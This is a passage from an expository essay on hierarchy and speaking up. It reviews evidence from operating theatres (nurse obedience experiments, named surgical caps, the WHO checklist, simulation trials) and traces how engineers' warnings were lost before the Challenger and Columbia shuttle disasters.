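An operating theatre hides most of the signs of rank that are visible in a cockpit. Everyone wears scrubs (plain cotton clothes issued by the hospital), a cap and usually a mask, and a sterile gown covers any name badge. The team still has a hierarchy. A senior surgeon and a senior anaesthetist may be working with two trainees, a scrub nurse who hands over the instruments, a circulating nurse who fetches supplies, a technician and a student, and some of them may have first met that morning.

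In the early 1990s, babies and children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. Brennan, a surgeon, and Davidson, an airline captain, recall in *Improving patient safety* that the public inquiry described the teams there as "profoundly hierarchical". The inquiry found that rank influenced whose questions people in the hospital listened to, so staff could be ignored when they spoke up as well as discouraged from speaking. Brennan and Davidson argue that medicine still has the steep authority gradient that aviation has worked to reduce. Their article is an opinion piece without data, but many hospitals share the view and have copied parts of aviation's crew resource management. Hospitals have also tried two cheaper measures, changing what staff wear and scripting what they say before an operation.

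### What a uniform stands for

The effects of changing what staff wear are hard to control because staff disagree about what clothes mean. Pratt and Rafaeli (1997), in *Organizational dress as a symbol of multilayered social identities*, studied a hospital rehabilitation unit whose nurses were divided over whether to wear scrubs or street clothes. Street clothes suggested that the patients were recovering and would soon go home, while scrubs suggested that they were still ill and that the nurses were there to give medical care. The nurses were therefore arguing partly about what kind of work rehabilitation nursing was. Pratt and Rafaeli found that the same clothes took on different and often contradictory meanings as the nurses moved from one issue to another.

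The white nursing uniform became popular in the early twentieth century because of new findings about germs, according to an article in American Nurse. By the 1960s some nurses saw it as a sign of dependence on doctors. Putting everyone in identical scrubs to flatten the hierarchy may make nurses feel less like professionals without changing how surgeons feel. However, Pratt and Rafaeli's evidence comes from a single unit and concerns identity, so it doesn't show whether either kind of clothing made nurses more likely to question doctors.

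Writers usually cite two experiments on passers-by as evidence that a uniform changes behaviour. In one, *The Social Power of a Uniform* (Bickman, 1974), an experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped people in the street and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger or move away from a bus stop. People complied more with the guard than with the other two. The milkman also wore a uniform, so a uniform alone doesn't explain the difference. People presumably associate a guard's uniform, but not a milkman's, with the right to give orders.

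In the second experiment, Bickman varied whether people were being watched when they decided whether to hand over the dime. Surveillance made no difference to the guard's power, which suggests that people were not obeying out of fear of being caught. Bickman concluded that they probably saw the guard as a legitimate authority. But college students who answered his questionnaires did not rate the guard as more powerful or more legitimate than the milkman or the civilian. Either legitimacy is the wrong explanation, or people are poor at reporting how a uniform affects them. The second possibility would help explain why so few first officers in the airline survey named status as a reason for their silence.

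Obeying an instruction to give a stranger a dime is very different from keeping quiet about a surgeon's mistake. The passers-by in Bickman's experiment had no special knowledge that the request was wrong, whereas a nurse who sees that a swab is missing from the count knows there is a problem and may disregard what she knows.

### Two telephone orders for an overdose

A doctor's authority can work even when the nurse cannot see a white coat or any other clothing. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on this in 1966. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten in the medicine cabinet and give a patient 20 milligrams, although the label gave a maximum daily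 dose of 10 milligrams. He said that he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes.

The order broke hospital rules because nurses were not supposed to take drug orders by telephone and the medicine was not on the ward's stock list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses still went to give the dose, and a hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient. The drug was a harmless placebo.

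The interviews afterwards suggest that roughly ten of the 22 nurses showed deference in the strict sense, although teachers and textbooks often present the 95 per cent as a measure of it. About half of the 21 nurses had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they did not knowingly give way. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, much like the first officer who assumes that the captain has a reason.

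Even among those ten, status is not the only possible explanation. The nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. A nurse may comply to avoid a quarrel, whatever she thinks of the doctor's judgement, or because everyone on the ward routinely breaks the telephone rule.

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the telephone call experiment under different conditions and got nearly the opposite result. The table is based on Simply Psychology's account of both experiments.

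| | Hofling (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor none of the nurses had met | The name of a real doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar, invented for the experiment | Valium, which the nurses knew well |
| Colleagues | Nurses on night duty with little chance to ask anyone | Nurses free to consult colleagues |
| Nurses ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

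All three conditions changed together, so these results can't show how much each one contributed. JoVE, which publishes teaching material on research methods, credits the chance to talk to colleagues, but the design cannot show that. The familiar caller is the least likely explanation, because an order should carry more weight when the nurse knows the doctor is real. The familiar drug is a strong candidate, because Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew from experience what too much Valium does, while Hofling's had only a label as a reason to question the doctor's instruction. Colleagues could have noticed an overdose that the first nurse had missed, and could also have given her the confidence to refuse. The experiments were also eleven years apart, and the samples were small.

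If the familiar drug made the difference, status influences junior staff most when they have the least independent evidence. Student nurses and new trainees would then be the most likely to give way, and training in pharmacology would protect patients from bad orders as well as from nurses' own mistakes. An operating theatre has some features of each experiment. The staff can see one another and usually know who the surgeon is, as in the 1977 experiment. But the surgeon may be doing something that only another surgeon could judge, and there may be no time to ask one.

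Hofling's team also described the telephone call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. This group had not received the calls, and most were students with nothing at stake, so the size of the gap between their answers and the other nurses' conduct means little. The gap is still a reason to be careful with questionnaires about speaking up, and most research on what surgical teams wear relies only on questionnaires.

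### Names and roles on caps

A surgical cap is one of the few places where a name stays visible during an operation. Campaigners in the "theatre cap challenge", who want names printed there, argue mainly that this helps closed-loop communication, in which the speaker names the recipient, the recipient repeats the important part, and the speaker confirms it. If the speaker instead asks "Can someone check the pressure?", four people may each think that another will do it. *Improving teamwork and communication in the operating room* (van Dalen, Swinkels and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which messages addressed to a particular person were more likely to get a proper answer. Staff who know each other's names should therefore get proper answers more often.

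People who operate together often do not know each other's names. In an Amsterdam hospital, van Dalen and colleagues recorded 34 keyhole operations on the digestive system and later brought the teams together to discuss them. Before each discussion, they asked those present to write down the names of the others. Only 40 of 98 could name everyone they had operated with.

Rank had a large effect on whose names people knew. Respondents remembered the main surgeon's name 93 per cent of the time and the medical intern's 32 per cent of the time. All ten interns who answered could name the surgeon, but only three of eleven surgeons could name the intern. None of the six anaesthetists who had worked with an intern could name the intern.

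This weakens the case for caps as an aid to escalation. An intern who sees the surgeon about to make a mistake already knows the surgeon's name. Caps would mostly help senior staff address junior staff, which is useful in an emergency but sends information and orders down the hierarchy. The anaesthetist is an exception, being the right person to tell about a problem with the patient's breathing, but one whose name colleagues remembered only 59 per cent of the time. Caps may also help indirectly if juniors speak more readily to people who know their names. One member of staff in Amsterdam reported feeling more part of the team when all their colleagues could address them by name.

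After the memory test, the hospital put stickers for names and roles in the changing rooms. About a year later, a student observed 230 people and found 103 wearing a sticker, only 42 of them on their cap. The others wore it on the chest or on a badge, where a gown would cover it. Those who refused made comments such as "I am not new" and "it feels like kindergarten". Van Dalen and colleagues did not repeat the memory test afterwards, so they recommended stickers because of the size of the problem, not because they had measured an improvement.

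In *Surgical caps displaying team members' names and roles improve effective communication*, Douglas, Demeduik and colleagues (2021) asked 236 staff at a hospital in suburban Melbourne to rate the day's teamwork from 1 to 5, before and after giving each of them an embroidered cap. The median rating was 4 both times. Ratings as a whole shifted upwards by more than chance would easily explain, and midwives accounted for most of the change, with their median rising from 3 to 4. Midwives visit the theatre only for deliveries, so they probably had the most names to learn. The share of staff who said they knew everyone's name rose from 15 to 31 per cent.

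Only 107 of the 236 completed the second questionnaire. Some received caps with their names printed upside down, others found the cap did not cover their hair, and many, particularly midwives and trainee doctors, had moved to other posts. The statistical test compared all 236 earlier answers with the 107 later ones as if they came from different people. Since midwives began with the lowest ratings, losing many of them would have raised the overall ratings even if the caps had no effect, but it would not explain the improvement among the midwives who remained.

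Only four of the hospital's 30 surgeons enrolled, compared with 37 of its 60 anaesthetists. Named caps can do little to make surgeons more approachable if few surgeons wear them, and the people most willing to volunteer may already have been the easiest to speak to.

Douglas and colleagues came close to measuring escalation when they asked respondents whether they had been unable at any point in the day to communicate effectively with the team about something. They report no result for this question. The title's claim about "effective communication" is based on ratings of teamwork and on how many names people said they knew.

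The largest of these projects, at the University of California San Diego, also had mixed results. *Call me Ishmael* (2024) reports that the hospital delivered 1,420 caps and surveyed 383 staff beforehand and 212 afterwards. Respondents became more likely to say that they knew people's names and roles, that others knew theirs, and that they felt comfortable communicating across professions. Their agreement that communication in the operating room was excellent did not change. About 65 per cent agreed that the caps made it easier to talk to colleagues, and 57 per cent that they improved patient care, but the hospital's records showed no significant difference in deaths or complications. That is weak evidence against the caps, because they would have to prevent a great many errors to produce a detectable change in those records. The project also had no comparison group, and staff who had received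 a free cap may have answered more favourably out of politeness.

Similar surveys have followed elsewhere. Wong, Nassar and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions of Use of Names, Recognition of Roles, and Teamwork*, found that Stanford clinicians who said colleagues used their names more often also reported the greatest improvement in teamwork. The same people gave both answers, so general enthusiasm for the caps could have produced the link. Peake, Smirk and Debelak (2024), in *Indigenous art-themed personalised theatre caps improve patient perioperative experience*, surveyed patients as well as staff in Darwin, Australia, and most patients found the caps helpful.

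### Watching teams instead of asking them

Two randomised trials did more than ask staff for their impressions. *The Impact of Personalised Surgical Caps on Teamwork and Communication* (Giordano, Bosco and colleagues, 2025) summarises one of them, a pilot trial by Brodzinsky and colleagues in which observers counted uses of names and missed communications during caesarean sections. They counted 43 uses of names and 16 missed communications with labelled caps, compared with 34 and 20 with plain caps. Neither difference was statistically significant, and counts this small could easily differ by this much by chance.

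Teams in the same trial also described how communication had gone. With labelled caps, 91 per cent called it easy and free of barriers, compared with 65 per cent with plain caps, a statistically significant difference. The labelled caps may have improved communication in ways the observers did not count, or people may have rated it more highly because they liked the caps. Giordano and colleagues conclude from five studies that the evidence for caps is consistent, but the results that agree are nearly all staff's own reports.

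*Impact of named caps on anesthesia and intensive care team performance* (Garnier, Mattatia and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. In the study, 112 French doctors, nurses and nursing assistants took part in 32 simulated emergencies, such as a trauma case or a failing heart. The same teams worked sometimes with named caps and sometimes without, and instructors scored their leadership, teamwork and handling of tasks out of 44. Teams averaged 37 with the caps and 33 without, although the plausible range for the difference ran from less than 1 point to almost 8. Participants' sense of belonging to a united team did not change significantly.

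The instructors did not know what the study was about, but they could see the caps, and a team that uses names may look better organised than it is. More importantly for raising concerns, no senior person made a deliberate mistake for the others to catch, so teams could gain points by dividing up tasks and sharing information quickly without anyone needing to contradict the leader.

None of the cap studies includes that test. They also can't distinguish the effect of the name from that of the role, because every cap carried both. A first name makes people more equal, or at least more familiar, but the label "medical student" does the reverse and might lower a surgeon's opinion of the wearer's competence, as the word "copilot" did among the student aviators. A trial could separate these effects by giving some teams caps with names only.

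Printing roles on caps can also correct mistakes about rank. Giordano and colleagues describe a survey of 64 American surgical trainees who had worn labelled caps for six months. Among women and trainees from under-represented minorities, 38 of 40 said the caps had reduced mistakes about their role, compared with 5 of the 24 others. A surgeon whom colleagues take for someone more junior has formal authority without the status that normally goes with it. The word "surgeon" on her cap may make people listen to her, an effect that depends on keeping the hierarchy visible.

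### The pause before the incision

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, published in 2008, has three parts: before the patient goes under anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. In the second part, often called the time-out, everyone stops work. The team members introduce themselves by name and role, then confirm the patient's identity and the operation. The surgeon then describes any critical steps and the expected blood loss, the anaesthetist raises any concerns about the patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile and report any equipment problems.

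The safety checklist guarantees nurses a turn to speak, though they speak last and mainly about sterility and equipment. A nurse who doubts the surgeon's plan still has to depart from the script to say so. The introductions are meant to make it easier to raise any concern. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the checklist's development, has argued that people who have already spoken once in a room are more likely to speak again when something goes wrong. If he is right, a student who introduces herself before an operation is a little more likely to mention a missing swab during it.

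Teams often skip the introductions on the checklist. Before the name caps arrived in Melbourne, 35 per cent of the staff whom Douglas and colleagues surveyed said introductions had taken place that day, and 53 per cent said they had not. In van Dalen and colleagues' study in Amsterdam, a coordinator watched all 34 operations and saw about one staff surgeon in four lead an official round of introductions, but the official record showed introductions as complete in all 34 cases.

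Van Dalen and colleagues gave the teams questionnaires straight after the operations, and in 82 per cent of the 238 responses staff said that the whole team had been introduced. Some may have been repeating the expected answer. Others may have counted something less formal, since a nurse usually wrote everyone's name on a whiteboard beforehand and many of the staff already knew each other. The observation comes from one person in one theatre, but it is a clear example of the decoupling of paperwork from practice that Meyer and Rowan described.

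It is also unclear whether introductions even help staff remember each other's names. Respondents who said the team had been introduced remembered the scrub nurse's name 65 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who said it had not. For the intern's name, the figures were 38 and 33 per cent. Very few respondents reported no introductions, so a real benefit could have gone undetected. But someone who hears eight names in thirty seconds, from people in masks, would probably not remember many of them.

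Other hospitals have found similar gaps. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations on children at an American hospital and never saw a team carry out every item on the checklist, although the hospital's records showed that staff completed it every time.

### Whether the checklist saves lives

The checklist owes its reputation to a study by Haynes and colleagues (2009) in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Manila and rural Tanzania. They followed about 3,700 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and about 4,000 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of serious complications from 11 to 7 per cent. No hospitals continued without the checklist for comparison, although people sometimes call the study a trial. Staff who knew that researchers were counting complications may have taken more care in other ways.

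Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied the adoption of checklists across a whole health system. They compared the three months before and the three months after the change at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The result for deaths was compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise. A modest benefit therefore remains possible, but the result rules out one as large as in the earlier study, in which the death rate almost halved.

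Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve, since their death rate was lower at the start. Another explanation, from the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, is that many of the teams probably hadn't really used the checklist. The hospitals had to publish how often they completed it, and they reported almost perfect figures. The Amsterdam record was perfect too. If teams can so easily tick the boxes without doing the checks, Ontario's results show the effect of requiring a checklist. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part and had researchers helping them, so their results come closer to showing the effect of using one.

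That explanation is plausible, but it is too convenient if its supporters apply it only to disappointing results. To test it, researchers would have to watch how teams perform the time-out and see whether the attentive ones have fewer complications. Those teams are probably more careful in other ways too, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

Neither study counted warnings, so they don't show whether the ritual helps people speak up. The checklist also includes giving antibiotics before the first cut, which prevents infections even if nobody says anything. A fall in complications could come entirely from items like this. To test the effect of introductions alone, researchers could have only some teams introduce themselves, then stage an error with every team an hour later.

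### The senior doctor's manner

In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) placed trainee anaesthetists in a simulated airway emergency with a senior anaesthetist who made scripted wrong decisions. He behaved hierarchically with some trainees and inclusively with others, but his manner made no significant difference to how likely they were to speak up.

This result casts doubt on the widespread belief that friendlier seniors would solve the problem. Trainees may respond to the senior's position rather than his personality, or they may bring expectations from years of earlier training, as Detert and Edmondson's work on unexamined rules about bosses would suggest. But simulations of this kind tend to be small, so they can miss a moderate effect. They also give the actor playing the senior only a few minutes to seem approachable, far less than the months a real senior has.

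Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a senior surgeon who either encouraged them to speak up or discouraged them from doing so. The surgeon then made a planned mistake during a simulated operation. Of the students he had encouraged, 82 per cent spoke up, compared with 30 per cent of those he had discouraged.

Differences between the two trials could explain their different results. The surgeon addressed speaking up directly, while Friedman's anaesthetist varied his general manner, and students may need explicit permission more than warmth. The surgeon's trial also compared encouragement with discouragement rather than with ordinary behaviour, so part of the gap may reflect how easily a senior can silence a student. The trial therefore does not show that an invitation to speak up would raise the rate by anything close to 52 points in a theatre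 where nobody had discouraged the student.

Weiss and colleagues (2018) analysed what senior doctors said during simulated emergencies and how often others then spoke up. Trainee doctors contributed more when the senior doctor said "we" more often. Nurses contributed more when the senior doctor explicitly asked for their views and showed appreciation for what they said. Perhaps "we" reassures fellow doctors, while nurses need a direct invitation. The senior doctors chose their own words, however, so they may have become more inclusive because their teams were already talking.

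The same difficulty affects a larger simulation by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), which Simply Psychology summarises. An actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 teams a wrong drug order while they were trying to revive a child, and half of the teams carried it out. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the actor behaved more hierarchically. Nobody assigned his manner at random, so he may have seemed more commanding in front of teams that were already deferring to him. Friedman's trial controlled the senior's manner, so it is better evidence on this point, although Delaloye and colleagues studied complete professional teams and recorded what they did to the patient.

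The simulators remove most of the career risk, since an actor cannot fail a trainee or refuse a reference. Half of the teams still followed the order, which suggests that fear of dismissal is not the whole explanation. This does not establish that status explains the rest, because a team in the middle of a resuscitation may not notice a wrong drug or may believe that the senior doctor knows best, which is reasonable if he usually does.

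### Teaching people to challenge

Hospitals have also borrowed the scripted challenge from aviation. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainee anaesthetists the "two-challenge rule", under which someone whose concern gets no satisfactory answer raises it again and then takes further action. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively in a second simulation than in the first. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from guessing that the second scenario would also contain a mistake.

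Raemer and colleagues (2016) did include a comparison group, randomly assigning 71 qualified anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulation in which they had several opportunities to object. The workshop made no significant difference. The participants were experienced specialists, not trainees, so their habits may have been more fixed. They may also have already known how to phrase an objection but held back for reasons that a workshop does not address.

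Violato and colleagues (2022) tested students soon after training of this kind, according to Simply Psychology. Fifty-nine students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine assisted an actor playing a senior anaesthetist, who repeatedly failed to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight students challenged him directly and 21 did not. A writing task that some students did beforehand had no significant effect. The researchers also gave some students a heavier mental workload, expecting it to discourage challenges, but those students challenged him more.

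Nobody predicted that last result, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The busier students may have had less attention to spare for how they would appear. The 21 who did not challenge him can't all have missed the problem, since the anaesthetist was failing in front of them. Some may have hinted at it, but the score counted only direct challenges.

All three training studies tried to change the person giving the warning. Brennan and Davidson point to an aviation rule that applies to the person receiving it. An airline can discipline even its most senior captain for ignoring a concern from the most junior co-pilot. Brennan and Davidson ask whether the same is true in medicine. Such a rule would give a surgeon a reason to answer the student whatever he thought of her status, but neither their paper nor the other studies here tested whether it works.

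## NASA's launch and mission reviews: Challenger, Columbia and the Navy comparison

A first officer or a nurse who sees a danger is usually within a few feet of the person who can act on it. In NASA's space shuttle programme, the engineers who knew a part best often worked for a contractor in another state, several layers of management below the official who approved the launch. Their warnings had to pass through formal reviews, and which ones reached that official depended a good deal on how someone along the way had classified the problem.

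NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with a crew of seven. Engineers had raised concerns about the danger before both losses. The official inquiries published testimony, emails and meeting transcripts, which record in unusual detail what people told each other and include one message that its writer never sent.

### How NASA certified a shuttle as ready

The Flight Readiness Review was a series of reviews at four levels, from Level IV at the bottom to Level I at the top. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, contractors at Level IV first certified in writing to NASA's Level III project managers that the parts they had built were ready to fly. At Level II, the shuttle programme manager in Texas received an endorsement for every part of the shuttle, including the contractor's assurance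 that its design and performance were up to standard. About two weeks before launch, NASA's associate administrator for space flight chaired the Level I review, attended by the chief engineer, the directors of the NASA centres and senior contractors.

A Mission Management Team took charge 48 hours before launch. It met the day before launch to settle outstanding items, and officials at the top two levels encouraged staff to report anything new.

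Challenger broke apart because a joint in one of its booster rockets leaked. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to stop hot gas from escaping. In 1985, after an inspection showed that a primary ring had failed in flight, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. The constraint required someone to resolve the problem or waive the constraint before each launch, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row.

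| Level | People responsible for Challenger | What they knew about the seals before launch |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Engineers and managers at Morton Thiokol, in Utah | The engineers advised against launching in the cold, and the managers reversed that advice |
| III | Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama | Both heard the engineers' argument |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager | He did not know about the constraint, the waivers or the argument |
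| I | Jesse Moore, the associate administrator | He did not know about them either |

No rule obliged Mulloy to tell Aldrich or Moore about a waiver. They might still have learned about the seals from the anomaly log, because projects had to record every in-flight anomaly and Level II had to close each entry formally. But the booster project had decided that O-ring erosion was not an anomaly, so it did not log it. The paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews was several inches thick and did not mention the seals. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that everyone had known about them, and the commissioners found the discrepancy between his testimony and the documents disturbing.

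A doubt reached senior managers if someone lower down called the problem an anomaly, refused to waive a constraint, or showed that it violated the Launch Commit Criteria, the written limits for a launch. In the last hours before launch, managers also asked each contractor whether it was "go" or "no-go".

On the morning of Challenger's launch, ice covered the launch tower. Engineers at Rockwell International, which built the orbiter (the winged part that carried the crew), could not predict whether the ice would break loose and hit the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, the president of the division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. One of them, Robert Glaysher, told the Mission Management Team that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich, who led the meeting, recalled hearing that Rockwell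 would not give an "unqualified go" because the ice posed a small extra risk that nobody could quantify. Another NASA official said Rockwell's statement had not sounded like its normal "no-go".

Petrone's message became much weaker within a few hours, although the people who passed it on were all senior. The study of airline pilots linked hinting to junior rank, but it can evidently also happen between vice-presidents and their customer. The vagueness may have been partly honest, because Rockwell's vice-president of engineering thought serious damage was unlikely but could not prove it wouldn't happen, and neither "go" nor "no-go" expresses that.

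The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous but also criticised NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The ice played no part in the accident.

### The teleconference on the eve of the launch

High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January 1986. NASA immediately asked the contractors and project managers whether they saw any obstacle to flying the next morning, and nobody raised a concern about the boosters. At a two o'clock meeting, Mulloy reported no constraints on them and, according to his testimony to the Rogers Commission, said he would report any change. The Thiokol engineers who had an objection did not meet until about half an hour later, when a manager at the company's plant in Utah called them together to discuss the forecast of a night far below freezing.

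The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, compared using a cold seal to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had passed the primary ring in two joints. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

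Thiokol raised the problem with NASA in a call at a quarter to six. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, thought the company was recommending a delay and suggested bringing in Marshall's director and warning Aldrich. Reinartz, on the same call, heard only "some questions and issues" that needed looking into. He later confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to take the matter to Level II was his.

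A second call began at about 8.45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. The Commission lists 34 participants. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either.

Several people on the call challenged the evidence. One pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so the cold might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. When others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying to get the necessary data since October. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled". Boisjoly remembered this as being about the recommendation,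 while Hardy told the Commission he had meant Thiokol's reading of the data. Hardy added that he would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice.

Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line to confer with his colleagues. The discussion lasted about half an hour. By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, opened it by saying that they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Boisjoly did not recall any of the other engineers speaking. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Then Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager decided to recommend the launch.

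When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation from a handwritten page. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, went on arguing in person with Mulloy and Reinartz. He told them that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. They told him it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

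At about five the next morning, Mulloy and Reinartz told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone had agreed there was no problem. The director later said he would have objected if he had known almost all the engineers opposed the flight. Challenger took off at 11.38 and broke apart 73 seconds later.

### Why the managers changed their minds

Lund's testimony contains the clearest sign of deference. Marshall's managers had always demanded proof that the boosters were ready, and he had never known them to press for a launch instead. Their reaction, he said, "made me ponder of what I'd missed". He treated the disagreement of people he respected as evidence about the seals. But Mulloy had also given him technical arguments, which may partly explain why he changed his mind.

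The burden of proof also shifted during the evening to those who opposed the launch. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund said. He did not notice the reversal until days later, though Boisjoly felt it at the time. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have met this standard, because five of the seals held even on the day of the accident. Lund's seniority as a vice-president did not help him meet it, because he had no more data on cold rubber than Boisjoly did.

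Mason outranked Lund, but Lund had the formal authority to stand by his department's advice. With his remark about the hat, now famous as an example of rank overriding expertise, Mason was asking Lund to judge that advice by a different standard. Boisjoly told the Commission that a manager may listen to an engineer and then decide otherwise, so he had seen no point in doing anything further. He accepted the managers' authority but not their judgement, so he did not defer in the sense relevant here.

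The silence after Reinartz's question is harder to explain. Boisjoly had already told everyone on the line why the cold worried him, but NASA's managers had not heard the private discussion and did not know that he still disagreed. By then his company had announced its position to its customer, and speaking up would have meant contradicting four of its managers in public. Reinartz's question gave each participant a turn to speak, but only to dissent from a decision that others had just announced. The more pessimistic of the two predictions describes this kind of ritual.

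The Commission put more weight on money, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's comments had much influenced him and suggested that they had probably affected the junior engineers more, since managers deal with people all the time. That is an odd explanation, because it was the managers who changed their position. Mason also said that the private discussion had brought out the technical point that rings had still sealed in tests with large pieces cut out of them.

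### A knowing gamble or a gradual change of standard

*Power to Explore*, an official history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, and adds that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The phrase in brackets matters because a manager who should have known that a seal might fail may sincerely believe that it will hold, and so would not be knowingly risking the crew's lives by launching.

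In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers largely believed the risk was acceptable, rather than weighing it against the schedule and choosing the schedule. In her account, engineers and managers had found seal damage that the design did not allow, studied it, found a reason to tolerate it and flown again. Similar damage on the next flight was then familiar, and only something worse would have alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The readiness reviews contributed by certifying each decision, which set a precedent for the next review. She also argued that people on the teleconference were mostly following NASA's rules, including the expectation that an engineer would support an objection with numbers.

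The review records fit this account well. Aldrich searched them after the accident and found that the review for one early flight had quantified the O-ring erosion and expressed limited concern. A review in early 1985 cited that analysis and offered no new data. Later reviews mentioned only that erosion had happened again and was not of concern. Boisjoly had also accepted some damage to the seals. He told the Commission that he had a "comfort basis" for flying within the range of past experience, and he objected when the forecast fell far outside it.

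A telephone call at about half past eleven that night also supports Vaughan. Mulloy rang Aldrich to warn him that a storm had driven back the ships due to recover the boosters, so NASA would probably lose the parachutes. The written launch criteria listed weather in the recovery area as something to discuss, but did not cover the temperature of the joints. Mulloy did not tell Aldrich about the argument with Thiokol. He told the Commission that no criterion had been broken and that Level III had resolved the issue. A manager trying to hide every possible reason for delay would hardly have made this call, although lost parachutes were much less likely to stop the launch than the concern about the joints.

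Normalisation explains the years of flying with damaged seals better than it explains why four managers abandoned, within half an hour, advice their company had just given. The Commission's emphasis on the customer is a more convincing explanation of that reversal, even if the managers believed what they signed. The schedule probably mattered too. Mulloy admitted saying something to the effect that Thiokol's proposed temperature limit might prevent NASA from launching until April. He described this as a challenge to the engineers' logic and did not think anyone outside the room in Florida had heard it. Boisjoly believed his managers were under great pressure to launch, but said he was judging from the tone of the meeting.

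### The requests for images of Columbia

On 17 January 2003, the day after Columbia's launch, NASA engineers reviewing the film saw that a large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. None of the cameras had a clear view of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identifies three separate requests to have the military photograph the shuttle in orbit.

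| Date | Who asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida | Hale phoned a defence official on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a contractor's manager whose staff were analysing the damage, asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager in Texas | Austin phoned a defence office to ask what it would take |
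| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, emailed his manager, Paul Shack | Shack replied the next day that the orbiter office was not asking for outside images |

Rocha's team had little formal standing. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a clear link to the shuttle's managers, but nobody designated the engineers as one. Few managers took part in their discussions, so Rocha sent the request through his own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this route was part of the reason managers saw the request as something the engineers would merely like to have.

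On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the calls he and Hale had made. Ham phoned several managers to ask whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

Shortly before the board published its report, Wald and Schwartz (2003) wrote in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that a communication breakdown had left Ham unaware of the three requests. But according to the board, she knew that someone had asked for images, and she stopped the process without finding out who needed them. She has said that she did not know the team analysing the damage wanted them.

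The engineers did not know exactly what Ham had refused and took the news as a final answer to their own request. A manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The engineers wanted images to find out how bad the damage was, but to get them they had to show that it was bad enough to need them.

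### The email that Rocha did not send

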